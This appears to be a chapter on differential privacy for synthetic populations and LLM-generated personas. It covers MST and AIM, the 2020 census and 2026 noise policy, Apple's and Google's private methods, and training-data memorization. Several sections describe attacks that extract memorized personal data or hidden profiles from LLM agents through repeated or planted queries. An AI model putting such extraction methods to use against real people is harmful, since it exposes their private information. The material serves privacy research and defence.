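When a data holder publishes several protected results about the same people, their values of ε add up, because e^(ε₁) × e^(ε₂) = e^(ε₁+ε₂). This property, called composition, is why people speak of a privacy budget. It also limits what someone can learn by subtracting one result from another. If an employer publishes its counts of 48 and 47 chronically ill staff at ε = 0.5 each, the total is ε = 1. The noise in the difference between the published counts has a standard deviation of 4, so the difference reveals little about the person who joined this month.

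Under composition, the ε values of repeated answers add up. A client who obtained 100 fresh answers to the same question at ε = 0.5 could average them to within about 0.3 of the truth, and the total ε would be 50. Similarly, if a shop refits its simulated customers every month at ε = 1, the total ε over a year is 12 for a customer who appears in every month's data.

Adding cells to a table does not increase the privacy loss, because each patient falls into only one cell. A table with 1,000 cells can have the same ε as a single count, so the total privacy loss depends on how many tables include the same patients.

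Builders of realistic populations want many overlapping tables. Raab divided an ε of 1, and then of 10, equally among the 55 two-way tables from the 1901 census of Scotland, and both synthetic populations had very poor utility. With Laplace noise, a total ε of 10 would give each table 0.18, and the noise in every cell would have a standard deviation of about 8. With a total ε of 1, the standard deviation would be about 78. Noise of that size would overwhelm the many small counts in these tables.

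With tighter accounting, the noise grows roughly with the square root of the number of tables, in exchange for a small δ. The noise can still be too large for a small dataset. If the clinic published 1,000 attributes of its 100 patients at ε = 1, each count would need noise larger than the total number of patients.

### How MST and AIM choose their tables

Protecting all 55 tables would use too much of the privacy budget, so the usual approach is to protect a few selected tables and estimate the rest. MST, a method of this kind named after the spanning tree it builds, won a 2018 contest run by the US standards institute NIST. Raab reports that the UK's Office for National Statistics has used the approach to synthesise census data linked to deaths.

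MST first adds noise to the counts for each column separately, which for the clinic gives noisy counts by age, sex, postcode and diagnosis. To find the most strongly linked pairs of columns, it then compares the real two-way table for each pair with the table expected from the noisy counts if the two columns were independent. It picks pairs at random, and pairs with a large gap have a much higher chance of being picked. The choice has to be random because it could itself reveal something, for instance if two columns were linked only through one unusual patient.

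MST stops choosing pairs when they connect all the columns without forming a loop. Four columns need three pairs, and Raab's eleven would need ten instead of 55, so each table gets a much larger share of the budget. MST adds noise to the chosen tables, which then disagree slightly, perhaps with 31.4 diabetics in one and 28.9 in another. It fits the joint distribution that comes closest to all of them and draws synthetic records from it. Both steps are post-processing.

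The drawback is that MST preserves other links only indirectly. If the clinic's tree connects sex to diagnosis, diagnosis to age and age to postcode, the synthetic patients keep only the part of any link between sex and postcode that passes through diagnosis and age. If a women's hostel in the northern postcode raised the share of women among patients there, the synthetic data would lose most of that difference.

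AIM also starts from noisy single-column counts, but it works in rounds. In each round it compares its current model with the real data on many candidate tables and picks one, again partly at random, favouring tables where the model is wrong by much more than the noise would add. It then measures that table with noise and refits the model. If a round brings little improvement, AIM uses more of its privacy budget in each later round to reduce the noise. It can choose tables of three or more columns, and a larger budget lets it measure more of them. Users can also mark some tables as more important, which is useful to a builder who knows what the agents are for.

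### Where the measured attacks level off

Golob and colleagues tested attribute inference against six differentially private methods at nine privacy budgets, from ε = 0.1 to 1,000. The table shows the scores of three attacks on MST's output, using the census extract with 10,000 people and nine hidden attributes. Always guessing the most common answer scored about 10.

| Attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 10 | ε = 100 | ε = 1,000 |
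|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 16.0 | 22.1 | 24.1 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Naive Bayes | 15.5 | 17.6 | 23.5 | 25.0 | 24.4 |
| Golob and colleagues' strongest attack | 16.1 | 23.5 | 25.7 | 26.2 | 26.1 |

The other methods followed the same pattern. Averaged over the three attacks, increasing ε from 0.1 to 10 raised the score by 5.7 to 11.4 points, depending on the method. Increasing it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −0.9 and +3.4 points, and for three of the six methods the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. AIM was among the few methods whose score kept rising, mostly because of the naive Bayes attack.

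Golob and colleagues conclude that above ε = 10 the noise hardly matters, and the limit comes from what each method can represent. Attack scores level off for all six methods, even though the methods work differently. MST, AIM and MWEM-PGM fit joint distributions to noisy tables, PrivBayes builds a chain of conditional probabilities, PrivSyn adjusts a set of records until its two-way tables match the noisy ones, and PrivateGSD evolves a population by trial and error. On the health survey, where most attributes are yes-or-no, one attack's score against MST moved only from 42.2 to 44.2 over the whole range of ε, because the single-column counts already contained most of what the attacker could use.

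Membership inference, by contrast, keeps getting stronger against MST and PrivateGSD up to ε = 1,000. An attacker trying to reconstruct nine hidden attributes needs the links between them, and a method that keeps only a few tables discards most of those links, however accurate the tables are. Membership is a single yes-or-no question, and each count that becomes more exact adds a little evidence, as in the frequency test. Setting ε to 1,000 because the curve for attribute reconstruction is flat would therefore give up protection against membership inference.

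The flat curve also shows only average scores for particular attacks on two datasets. Someone could still find a better attack, or a person whose higher risk the average hides. The guarantee covers every attack and every person, but it provides almost no protection at these values, since e^1,000 has 435 digits.

Even ε = 10 is high when no measurements of leakage support the guarantee. Golob and colleagues illustrate this with randomised response, in which each person answers a sensitive yes-or-no question truthfully with a certain probability and otherwise gives the opposite answer. At ε = ln 9, about 2.2, each answer is true with probability 90%. This satisfies differential privacy, but an attacker who takes every answer as true will be right for about 90% of people.

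### One event, one user or one household

The guarantee protects one record, so it matters what a record contains. If a shop counts each visit as a record and publishes statistics at ε = 0.1, a customer who came once has strong protection. Removing a customer who came 100 times means removing 100 records, so the effective ε for that customer is 100 × 0.1 = 10.

To protect customers, the shop must define neighbours as datasets that differ by one customer's entire history. It must then limit each customer's influence, for example by using at most ten visits per person, and add noise in proportion to that limit. The limit gives frequent customers less weight in the statistics, which the shop may want anyway. For per-person profiles, such as the bank-card simulator's, protecting a single transaction would not adequately protect the person.

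The guarantee is also weaker for households. If each record is one person and ε is 1, a household of five has an effective ε of 5, which leaves little protection, as the table of limits shows. The same multiplication applies to any group with something in common. Twenty members of a small religious community would have a combined ε of 20, so the statistics could well reveal that the community exists and what its members tend to do. Any ε small enough to prevent this would also hide the patterns the statistics are meant to show.

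### What the proof does not cover

Differential privacy still allows inferences about a person from population patterns, so Mary, a smoker, would still pay a higher insurance premium after a differentially private study of smoking's health risks. The guarantee limits the memorization gap, which is how much more accurately someone can guess a fact about her because her data was included, but the guess can be accurate even without her data.

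The guarantee also does not cover choices the data holder makes by looking at the data before adding noise. Suppose the clinic lists only the diagnoses that occur among its patients and publishes a noisy count for each. The noise obscures the exact count, but a row that reads "Huntington's disease, 0.3" still reveals that some patient has the disease, because the clinic would otherwise have left the row out. Age bands cause the same problem if the clinic sets the top band at "97 and over" because its oldest patient is 97.

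Using a public list of categories, such as an official classification of diseases, prevents the choice of categories from revealing anything about the records. When no suitable list exists, partition selection can choose categories privately. The data holder counts how many records contain each candidate, adds noise to the counts and keeps only the candidates that pass a threshold. δ covers the small chance that a category found in only one record passes the threshold, and the selection uses part of the privacy budget.

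Software can also fail to do what the proof assumes. The Laplace mechanism uses real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In 2012 Ilya Mironov showed that, with a standard way of generating the noise, some outputs could occur only if the true count was 30 and others only if it was 29. An attacker could therefore sometimes work out the true count from the last digits of the output. Drawing whole-number noise with carefully written code avoids this.

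The limits that differential privacy places on attacks can be used to test a system's privacy claim. If a system is said to satisfy ε = 1 but an attack detects 10% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, over enough trials to rule out luck, the claim is false. A failed attack is much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because the system may have a flaw that the attack does not exploit.

### The 2020 census

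The largest use of differential privacy so far was the 2020 US census, which Golob and colleagues cite as a real deployment with a very high ε, about 19.61. The Census Bureau allotted 17.14 of that to data on people and 2.47 to data on housing units. An ε of 19.61 allows an attacker's odds to grow by a factor of up to about 330 million, so the formal guarantee alone is weak. But the Bureau divided this privacy budget among many counts, from the nation down to the block, and each block table got a small part of it.

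The Census Bureau's method for 2020 resembles building a synthetic population. The Bureau added noise to counts at each geographic level, adjusted the noisy counts to non-negative whole numbers that were consistent from the nation down to the block, converted them into individual records and tabulated those records. A 2020 block table is therefore a count of simulated residents. The Bureau kept some figures exact, including each state's total population.

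Desfontaines, a privacy researcher who defends differential privacy, writes in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that the Bureau adopted the method after its own attack on the 2010 tables because it kept the data more useful than the other methods that stopped the attack. He concedes that the data were less accurate than in 2010, but adds that the errors were also far more visible than the errors from swapping, which demographers had been able to ignore. He also says that some critics had themselves been reconstructing records from census tables and could no longer do so.

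The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) supports the intention behind the new protection but describes difficulties in implementing it. Republican officials in Alabama sued to block the method and eventually dropped the case, according to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026). A law group co-founded by Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, later sued to force the release of new results. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, judges dismissed that case in February 2026 because the time limit had passed, and dismissed a second version in July for lack of standing. The plaintiffs have appealed to the Supreme Court.

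The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that decide seats in Congress, so the most common political charge, that noise moved seats between states, is wrong. Beth Jarosz, Chris Dick and Dorian Caal made this point in a reply to a senator, which The Census Project's *October 2025 Census Project Update* (2025) summarises. They also found that within states the method typically benefited rural areas. The more serious objection is that noise makes the counts for small places less accurate. Noise that hardly matters for a county can change a hamlet's count from six to three, and forcing the counts to be non-negative tends to lower them in crowded places and raise them in empty ones.

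### The ban on noise and the plans for 2030

In 2025 the Census Bureau was still comparing disclosure avoidance methods for the 2030 census. *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program* lists ten candidates for block populations, including suppression, rounding, three kinds of swapping, synthetic data and noise. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) ended that comparison on 4 June 2026. The order bans "noise infusion" from all statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, makes coarsening the preferred method, and permits suppression only as a last resort.

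The Census Bureau interprets the ban broadly. Its *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) counts swapping and synthetic data as noise. The Bureau gives accuracy as the reason for the policy, since users had come to trust noisy statistics less. The ban applies only to new products, so the 2020 results stay as they are. However, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has proposed republishing them without differential privacy and without noncitizens, according to the Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Data privacy concerns could mean less race and ethnicity data* (2026).

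Simulated populations are still allowed for some purposes. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports from a meeting with the Bureau's leaders that staff may use synthetic data for simulation, filling in missing values and writing code, but not as the final protection for a published product. Random rounding is also still possible with case-by-case approval, except for the 2030 census. The Bureau expects to publish a trial version of its new protection for that census in mid-to-late 2027 and make decisions in 2028, after public comment.

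The legal duty of confidentiality has not changed. Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or extremely unsafe. If the Bureau wants to stop reconstruction, the arithmetic for small areas supports his prediction of useless releases. A block of 50 residents, divided by sex and 38 age bands, has fewer than one person per cell on average, so rounding every cell to a multiple of ten would erase almost all the data. Raab's results for Edinburgh suggest that rounding would do much less damage in larger areas. Michael Hawes of the Census Bureau told the meeting that there would be unavoidable consequences.

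Hart writes that the Bureau has yet to say what method will replace formal privacy accounting. He also argues that choosing ε was always a policy decision about acceptable risk, though Bureau staff presented it as a technical one. That criticism is fair, and it applies equally to a minimum count of three or ten. But outsiders can at least check the choice of ε, whereas nobody can add up the combined risk of a few hundred rounded tables in the same way. After 2030, builders of American synthetic populations will probably have coarser neighbourhood tables and will have to invent more of the local detail.

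### Synthetic emails chosen by real inboxes

The Census Bureau sees every form before it adds noise. Apple described a method in 2025 in which each user's device adds the noise, so the company never sees the original data. Apple wanted test emails that resembled what its customers write, without collecting any real ones, to improve features such as email summaries.

A language model first writes many invented messages on a range of topics, without any knowledge of users' emails. One might be an invitation to play tennis the next day. Apple converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that captures its language, topic and length, and sends the embeddings to a small number of devices whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each device compares them with a few recent emails, finds the closest invented message and sends back a noisy signal. Apple adds up the signals to find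 the most popular messages. It can then make variants of these, for instance by replacing tennis with soccer, and run another round.

The signals are based on randomised response. Apple's description covers the simpler case of Genmoji, its tool for making custom emoji, where devices report whether they have seen a certain phrase and sometimes give a random answer instead. To see how this hides rare phrases, suppose 10,000 devices each tell the truth three times out of four and otherwise give the opposite answer, which corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If nobody has used the phrase, about 2,500 devices will still answer "yes", with a standard deviation of about 43. If 100 people have used it, the expected number rises to only 2,550, which Apple could not distinguish from chance. With 400 users it rises to 2,700, which is enough for Apple to detect. This is consistent with the company's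 statement that hundreds of people must use a term before it can be discovered.

A clinic that collected the data first and then added Laplace noise at the same ε would have an error of about one person instead of nearly 90. Adding noise on each device therefore suits a company with millions of users far better than a shop with 300 visits.

Apple's approach would work for personas too. A model could write thousands of invented customers, and real customers' devices could vote on which ones most resemble them. The model would supply every detail of the personas, so only the votes would depend on real people. The strength of the protection would depend on ε and on how often each device votes, but Apple's description doesn't give a figure for either.

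### Urania: summarising chats without showing them to the writer

*Urania*, by researchers at Google, applies differential privacy to the task that Clio performs with rules. As with Clio, a language model summarises each conversation, and software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups them. The steps after that differ:

1. A private clustering algorithm publishes only the centres of the clusters, with noise. Each conversation then belongs to its nearest centre.
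2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that fall below a threshold.
3. A language model picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200.
4. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone.

The model in the last step receives no conversations, so its work is post-processing, and the guarantee holds whether or not it follows instructions about private details. The total privacy loss, ε, is the sum of the losses from the centres, the sizes and the keyword counts, and the clustering adds a small δ. If each of the three losses were 1, the total ε would be 3. Each conversation belongs to only one cluster, so adding clusters does not increase the privacy loss. If noise lifts an empty cluster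 above the threshold, the system gives it random keywords, because skipping it would reveal that it was empty.

This design prevents the planted-conversation attack that worked on the copy of Clio. Suppose an attacker plants 49 conversations around a target's, and the target's disease is on the keyword list. The true count for that disease is 1, and the counts for dozens of other diseases are 0. With up to five keywords per conversation and a privacy budget of 1 for this step, the noise on each count has a standard deviation of about 7, so the target's disease does not stand out. A secret key of 24 random characters could not appear because it would not be on the list.

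The researchers tried several sources for the keyword list. One version builds it from public conversations. Others use software or a language model to propose keywords from private conversations and then apply partition selection, which adds to the total privacy loss. A list from public data adds no privacy loss but may miss new topics, so another version starts with the public list and adds keywords from private conversations.

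Urania's privacy guarantee applies to each conversation rather than each user, so the privacy loss for someone who discusses the same illness in 20 chats can be up to 20 times ε. Protecting whole users would require limiting how many chats each person contributes and adding more noise.

The researchers compared Urania with their own simplified version of Clio, since Anthropic's code is not public. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) reports that a test in the style of membership inference found very little leakage, and that evaluators preferred Urania's summaries to the unprotected ones. That study then used Urania on real conversations in which people asked Google's Nano Banana model to create or edit images. A company with that much traffic can tolerate the noise. In a shop's cluster of 60 visits, the same noise of about 7 would hide any keyword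 that only a few customers share, and the simulated shoppers would reflect little beyond the most common habits.

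## What the language model adds

A contractor who draws a simulated patient from the clinic's noisy tables gets a row such as "woman, 71, northern postcode, diabetes". To let clients interview her, the contractor has a language model add details, perhaps a name, a late husband, a career at the post office and a complaint about the clinic's receptionist. Differential privacy limits what the row can reveal about the clinic's patients, but whether the added details are safe depends on where the model got them.

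### Where the details come from

*Synonymix* (Chen and Kumar, 2026) shows a persona before and after this step. It began as one respondent's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The answers describe a 26-year-old Black man in a mid-Atlantic city who studied optometry, earns $50,000 to $59,999 and lived with only his mother at 16. A language model turned them into a first-person life story. In it, his mother irons a shirt while a Motown record plays, a biology teacher called Mr Alvarez shows him a slide of a rabbit's eye, and he goes through unpaid bills with his partner, Maya.

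His job and his mother's schooling come from the profile. The profile gives only a range for his income, and the model picked the story's figure of about $57,000 from within that range.

Most of the background details come from the model's general knowledge of how people live and how such stories are usually written. Chen and Kumar found the same fluorescent lamps and kitchen floors in several life stories, even after they switched to a sampling method meant to produce less likely text. Details like these are population inference. A model that adds blood-pressure tablets to the life story of a 71-year-old diabetic has learned from many texts that the two often go together, and it would add them even if Anna Berg had never lived.

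A detail can also come from text about a real person that the model memorized in training. Mr Alvarez is probably invented, but a reader can't tell, because a teacher taken from somebody's blog would look the same.

The privacy guarantee on the clinic's tables does not cover text the language model memorized in training. We can write the biography as B = f(T, θ), where T is the noisy tables, θ is the model's weights, and f includes the model's random choices. Because post-processing preserves differential privacy, removing Berg's record from the clinic's data changes the probability of any biography by at most a factor of e^ε for any fixed θ. This bound does not limit the effect of including a forum post by Berg in the model's training data, which can change θ. A biography could therefore repeat her post word for word even if the tables satisfy ε = 0.1. Lowering ε would not prevent this,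 because it adds noise to the tables and leaves θ unchanged.

If the contractor had fine-tuned the model on the clinic's letters to patients, θ would depend on the clinic's records, and the guarantee would fail for those records too.

### How often models reproduce training text

A model that completes a training passage correctly may have memorized it or may have guessed well. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) separate the two by measuring a memorization gap, the difference between how often a model completes passages it was trained on and passages it has not seen. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from articles dated after its training ended. They gave the model the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each passage and had it continue. It reproduced the next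 ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorization was good guessing. It reproduced the next 50 tokens for 0.74% of the training passages and for one later passage, which turned out to contain text the model had already seen.

A copied passage of 50 tokens, about 35 words, is strong evidence of memorization. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, counted such passages in the output of three open models by searching each model's entire training corpus. They generated ten outputs per prompt, each up to 256 tokens long.

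| What the model received | Outputs with a copied passage | Prompts with a copied passage in at least one of ten outputs |
|---|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% | 3.3–7.2% |
| A sentence similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% | 10.7–16.2% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% | 21.1–35.9% |
| Nothing | 1.9–41.4% | – |

A prompt that describes a persona is probably most like the first two rows. If the rate for everyday sentences held, a builder who generated a million personas would get 4,000 to 9,000 with a copied passage. Few of these passages would concern a private person. Everyday sentences mostly led the models into Bible passages, reading-comprehension texts and loops, and the longest matches without a prompt were mostly licences, computer code and templates. However, some copied passages occurred only once in the corpus, as a passage about an ordinary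 person probably would.

Names, phone numbers and email addresses are much shorter than 50 tokens, which makes it harder to tell whether a model memorized one or guessed it. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) collected 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the training data of the Pythia models. Given up to 80 tokens of the preceding text, the largest model they tested reproduced 13.6% exactly, including nearly 20% of the email addresses but under 5% of the phone numbers. They did not run the same test on addresses that were not in the training data, so some of the matches may be guesses.

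Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that most correct outputs of personal information are guesses. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages. When the largest model completed an email address correctly, on average about 90% of the address already appeared in the prompt, often because the prompt contained the person's name. The models produced phone numbers mainly when the prompt included a nearly identical number, such as a fax number. When the researchers excluded prompts with strong hints, the success rate fell to almost zero.

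Hints in the prompt cannot be the whole explanation. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gave the model GPT-J-6B a blank email header 5,000 times. Across three runs, the replies contained an average of 374 distinct addresses that appear in emails from the energy company Enron, which were part of the model's training data. The prompt contained no names to copy, though the model may have guessed some of these addresses by combining common names with the company's address format.

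This evidence suggests that a given persona will rarely leak private information, but that leaks are hard to rule out. None of these experiments tested persona writing or a current commercial chat model. Barmina and colleagues tested models that had not been trained as assistants, and such training could raise or lower the rates. The tests also all checked for exact or nearly exact wording, so they would miss a biography that retold a real person's life in different words.

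Builders can reduce the risk by choosing the identifying details themselves. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes how Nemotron-Personas, NVIDIA's collection of synthetic people, takes its names from public name-frequency data. A name drawn that way can match a real person only by chance. Builders can also leave out employers, dates and named acquaintances, the details most likely to identify a real person.

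### The Capital One experiment

Bouzid and colleagues, at the American bank Capital One, used card transactions to test whether a language model carries protected statistics faithfully into behaviour. They set aside 400 of their 2,000 cardholders for testing and summarised each of the other 1,600 in 27 statistics, including income, debt, average purchase and share of spending on food. They used AIM to generate differentially private personas from these statistics. PersonaLedger, a simulator that combines a language model with fixed rules, then produced the personas' transactions.

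For comparison, they applied AIM directly to a table of transactions with 12 columns. They trained a fraud detector on each synthetic dataset and tested it on the original transactions. The AUC is again 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The distribution error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original and synthetic shares in a column's categories, so 0.32 means that about a third of the records would have to change category to match.

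| ε | AUC, personas and simulator | AUC, direct synthesis | Error, personas and simulator | Error, direct synthesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.05 |

Reducing the noise did not make the simulator more accurate, so the noise was not the main source of its errors. Bouzid and colleagues attribute them to the language model's biases about typical customers. About 80% of the simulated cardholders were retired, compared with about 50% in the data. The model also put most transactions between 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. and missed the evening and night purchases. It accurately reproduced gender, day of the week and whether a purchase took place in the cardholder's home postcode.

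The comparison is not quite fair to the simulator, because its detector learned from about 5,000 transactions and the direct-synthesis detector learned from 80,000 with extra fraud cases. The privacy guarantees also differ. In the persona route, each record is a cardholder, so ε = 1 covers a cardholder's whole history. In direct synthesis, each record is a transaction. The 80,000 transactions came from 1,600 people, an average of 50 each, so the effective ε for a typical cardholder is about 50, which is hardly any protection.

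The persona route also has a gap. Bouzid and colleagues divided most of the statistics at quantiles, such as the incomes that split the cardholders into ten equal groups. These cut-offs come from the data, so they need noise and a share of the privacy budget, but the paper describes neither. The experiment put nobody's privacy at risk, because the "real" transactions came from a public simulation of 2,000 invented consumers. Bouzid and colleagues measured usefulness and ran no privacy attack, so the experiment is evidence about accuracy only.

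### Why drift does not protect anyone

It is tempting to think that a simulator that distorts its input this much must also hide it. Suppose the model leaves every retired cardholder retired and turns 60% of the working ones into pensioners. If a share p of the profiles are retired, the share of retired agents is

p + 0.6 × (1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.4p.

With p = 50%, this gives the 80% that Bouzid and colleagues saw. A client who knows the rule can reverse it to find p. If 84% of a large sample of agents are retired, then p is (0.84 − 0.6) / 0.4, or 60%. The client can learn the rule by running the same model on invented profiles and checking the output.

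The distortion does not hide individual profiles either. Under this rule, a working profile produces a working agent 40% of the time and a retired profile never does. An agent who works must therefore come from a working profile, and no finite ε bounds the ratio of the two probabilities.

Randomised response also distorts answers, but its designer chooses the distortion so that it covers every answer a person might give. A language model distorts details that conflict with what it would predict and copies the rest. The Capital One simulator reproduced gender accurately, and a model would probably also reproduce an unusual illness in a persona's prompt, since nothing would lead it to omit the most striking fact it was given.

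### Questioning an agent again and again

A client who can talk to an agent can infer parts of its profile without seeing it. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, studied personal assistants that remember their users. For example, an assistant that keeps suggesting vegetarian restaurants reveals that its user may be vegetarian, even if it never shows its notes. With ordinary requests and at most 16 follow-ups, their attack recovered the hidden information with an F1 score of 0.62, where 1 would mean finding every fact and inventing none. The best earlier method scored 0.10. In a smaller test on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0, the attack scored 0.50 with only three requests. Filtering the assistants' replies left much of the information recoverable, and stricter controls made the assistants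 less useful.

The users came from test sets, and the system was an assistant, not a simulated person. But a simulated person should be easier to question, because the client may ask anything and the agent is designed to answer as its profile would.

A client can also use repetition to distinguish details in the profile from those the model invents. For example, the client could open 20 new conversations with the same simulated patient and ask each time what her father did for a living. She will usually give the same answer if it is in the profile, while improvised answers will tend to vary. A model can also invent the same detail repeatedly, as with the kitchen floors, but the client can spot this by asking other agents the same question.

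A client who asks enough questions should be able to recover most of the profile, along with anything the model has memorized about it. If the profile came from tables protected by differential privacy, further questions can't increase the ε of those tables. Otherwise, the risk depends on how many real people the profile is based on.

### Personas seeded from a census

Nemotron-Personas fits a statistical model of the population to census tables, adds personality traits, and then has a language model write descriptions of each simulated person in two stages. The Korean edition has a million records, each with seven descriptions on topics such as work, travel and food.

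Two audits have compared the Korean edition with official statistics. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found that single attributes matched but three combinations did not, including degree subject by occupation. NVIDIA had documented that it treated some attributes as independent. This kind of error is harmless for privacy, because combinations generated by assuming independence contain no information about real graduates beyond the totals.

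*Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compares the personas' counts by sex, age group and province (204 cells) with official population data. The distribution error was 0.0181 against the population register for April 2026 and 0.0056 against the 2024 census of Korean nationals. Drawing a million people at random from that census table would give an error between 0.0045 and 0.0057, so on these three attributes the personas match the 2024 census about as closely as a random sample of that size would.

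Both audits measured fidelity, but Song and Hong's result also bears on privacy. NVIDIA did not name the tables it used or give their dates, but Song and Hong, outsiders who had only the personas, found a close candidate. They caution that this does not identify the actual source. A client could search in the same way for the tables that a company keeps secret.

The census cells contain about 209,000 people on average, so recovering them exposes nobody. Smaller cells carry less risk than their size suggests, because this release has only one persona for every 44 registered adults. Even if the model had fitted a cell exactly, a real person who is alone in it would appear as a persona only about 2% of the time. NVIDIA has published the software, so others can generate more personas, but they would only get closer to statistics that are mostly public. The remaining risk is in the text of the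 biographies. If a passage about a real person slipped into one, it could also pass into later models, because NVIDIA uses the personas to train them.

"Census-seeded" agents can also start from individual records. *MetaPersona* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) copies each agent's starting attributes from one respondent's row in the Census Bureau's public files, as GTA does. Using whole rows avoids implausible combinations of attributes. The paper then adds traits such as cognitive reflection, using relationships reported in published studies. These added traits are guesses from population patterns, but a client who recovers the age, occupation and income has recovered a real row. Anyone can download the same rows, so any privacy protection has to come from how the Bureau prepared the file. The paper evaluates its agents on three kinds of realism, none of which measures privacy.

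### Agents built from one person's answers

Some agents simulate a particular survey respondent. Pew Research Center built "digital twins" of its survey panellists in 2026 by giving a language model each person's demographics and earlier answers. *Necessary for What?* (Wang, Shan and Ku, 2026) measured how identifying such prompts are, using an earlier Pew survey. The table shows the share of respondents who were the only person in the public survey file with a given combination of details.

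| What the prompt contains | Respondents who are unique |
|---|---|
| Four demographic attributes | 0.1% |
| Eight earlier answers | 18% |
| Four attributes and eight answers | 90% |
| Fifteen attributes | 95% |

Someone with the file can find a row that is unique in it, even if the row's details are not unique in the country.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues measured how strongly an agent's answers depend on its profile by giving each model one respondent's answers together with a different respondent's demographics. In the survey, people with incomes of at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own shares or similar investments than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The gap was 51 points between agents whose prompts contained these two incomes, but only 2 points when the same agents were grouped by the actual incomes of the respondents whose answers they had been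 given. A client who asks about investments therefore learns a good deal about the income in the prompt. The profile is harder to infer from answers about attitudes, because the models often flattened or reversed the real differences between groups, especially religious ones.

Much of a respondent's record can be left out of the prompt. With the eleven open models Wang and colleagues tested, replacing the respondent's demographics with a census record or a Nemotron persona improved estimates for the whole population about as much as using the respondent's own. Only comparisons between groups needed the real demographics. A builder who wants national totals can therefore omit them, and questioning the agent cannot extract what it was never given. The respondent's earlier answers would still be in the prompt, as they are in Animarium's copied survey responses. Wang and colleagues measured what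 goes into the prompt but did not question the agents to see how much of it they would reveal.

Interviews contain far more personal detail than aggregate statistics. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues simulated 1,000 people from interviews about their lives. Chen and Kumar point out that the biographical detail that improves these simulations also increases the risk to the people interviewed. Removing names does little to reduce this risk, since language-model agents have already traced some of Anthropic's published interviews to their subjects. Li puts the price at under 50 cents and the time at about four minutes per transcript, and notes that interviewees had discussed their lack of technical confidence and uses of AI that their employers might not approve of.

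A simulated interviewee is in one way safer than a published transcript, because a client has to extract the facts one question at a time and the model mixes in invented ones. But the client can ask follow-up questions the original interviewer never asked, and can use every specific answer as a new search term. *MRMMIA* (2026) describes an attack for determining whether a particular statement is in a chat agent's memory. A client could use it on an interview agent to confirm a suspicion about someone they already had in mind.

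*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) lists exposure of sensitive attributes among the risks of detailed personal profiles, and recommends anonymised identifiers and approved data sources. These are sensible rules for handling data, but following them does not show what an agent reveals. None of the studies of survey or interview agents discussed here tested this, so builders have no measured leakage rate to rely on.

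### Agents that stand for a group

Chen and Kumar propose sharing life stories combined across a group instead of individual ones. A language model breaks each story into a network of people, places, events and values. The system then generalizes the events. For example, "Graduated from Harvard University" becomes "Graduated from University", linked to a separate entry for Harvard. It merges matching entries from different people into one large network. To create a new persona, the system takes a random walk through the network, weighted toward entries that fit a chosen theme, and a language model writes up the result.

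The test used 30 life stories that a language model had written around survey respondents' demographics. On questions with ordered options, the new personas' answers differed from those of the original life-story agents by 0.061 on average. Adding the life stories to bare demographics had shifted answers by 0.094, so the network lost less than the stories had added.

Their privacy measure is the largest share of a persona's entries that comes from any one person. It averaged 12.9% and never exceeded 19.5%, below their limit of 50%. They call this a "demonstrable privacy guarantee", but it guarantees very little. If a persona has 40 entries, 12.9% is about five facts from one life, and three facts (ZIP code, sex and date of birth) single out most Americans. Even one entry can be enough to expose someone. The person from the Netherlands whom membership inference exposed so easily had one unusual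 attribute out of 15, a share of 7%, which is well below the limit.

The measure also applies to only one persona at a time, while a client can request thousands. With enough requests, every rare entry will turn up, and entries that only one person contributed may appear together, because the network keeps the links between events in a person's life. Anyone who receives the network itself can read the entries and links directly. The system also labels entries with the people they came from, so a builder would have to remove those labels before sharing anything.

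Chen and Kumar mention a real remedy, partition selection, which drops entries that too few people share. They leave evaluating it for later because 30 people are too few. A rough calculation supports them. If each person contributes 40 entries, the noise on the counts has to hide all 40 at once. With Laplace noise at ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, an entry would need a noisy count of about 400 for the system to keep it safely, but at most 30 people can share an entry. With several thousand interviews, the system could keep common themes, but not the particular events that make the life stories worth collecting.

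Chen and Kumar also have not yet tried to trace the personas back to their sources, including with attacks by language models, and leave that for later work. The design has been tried only on invented people so far, and its safety for real people is untested.
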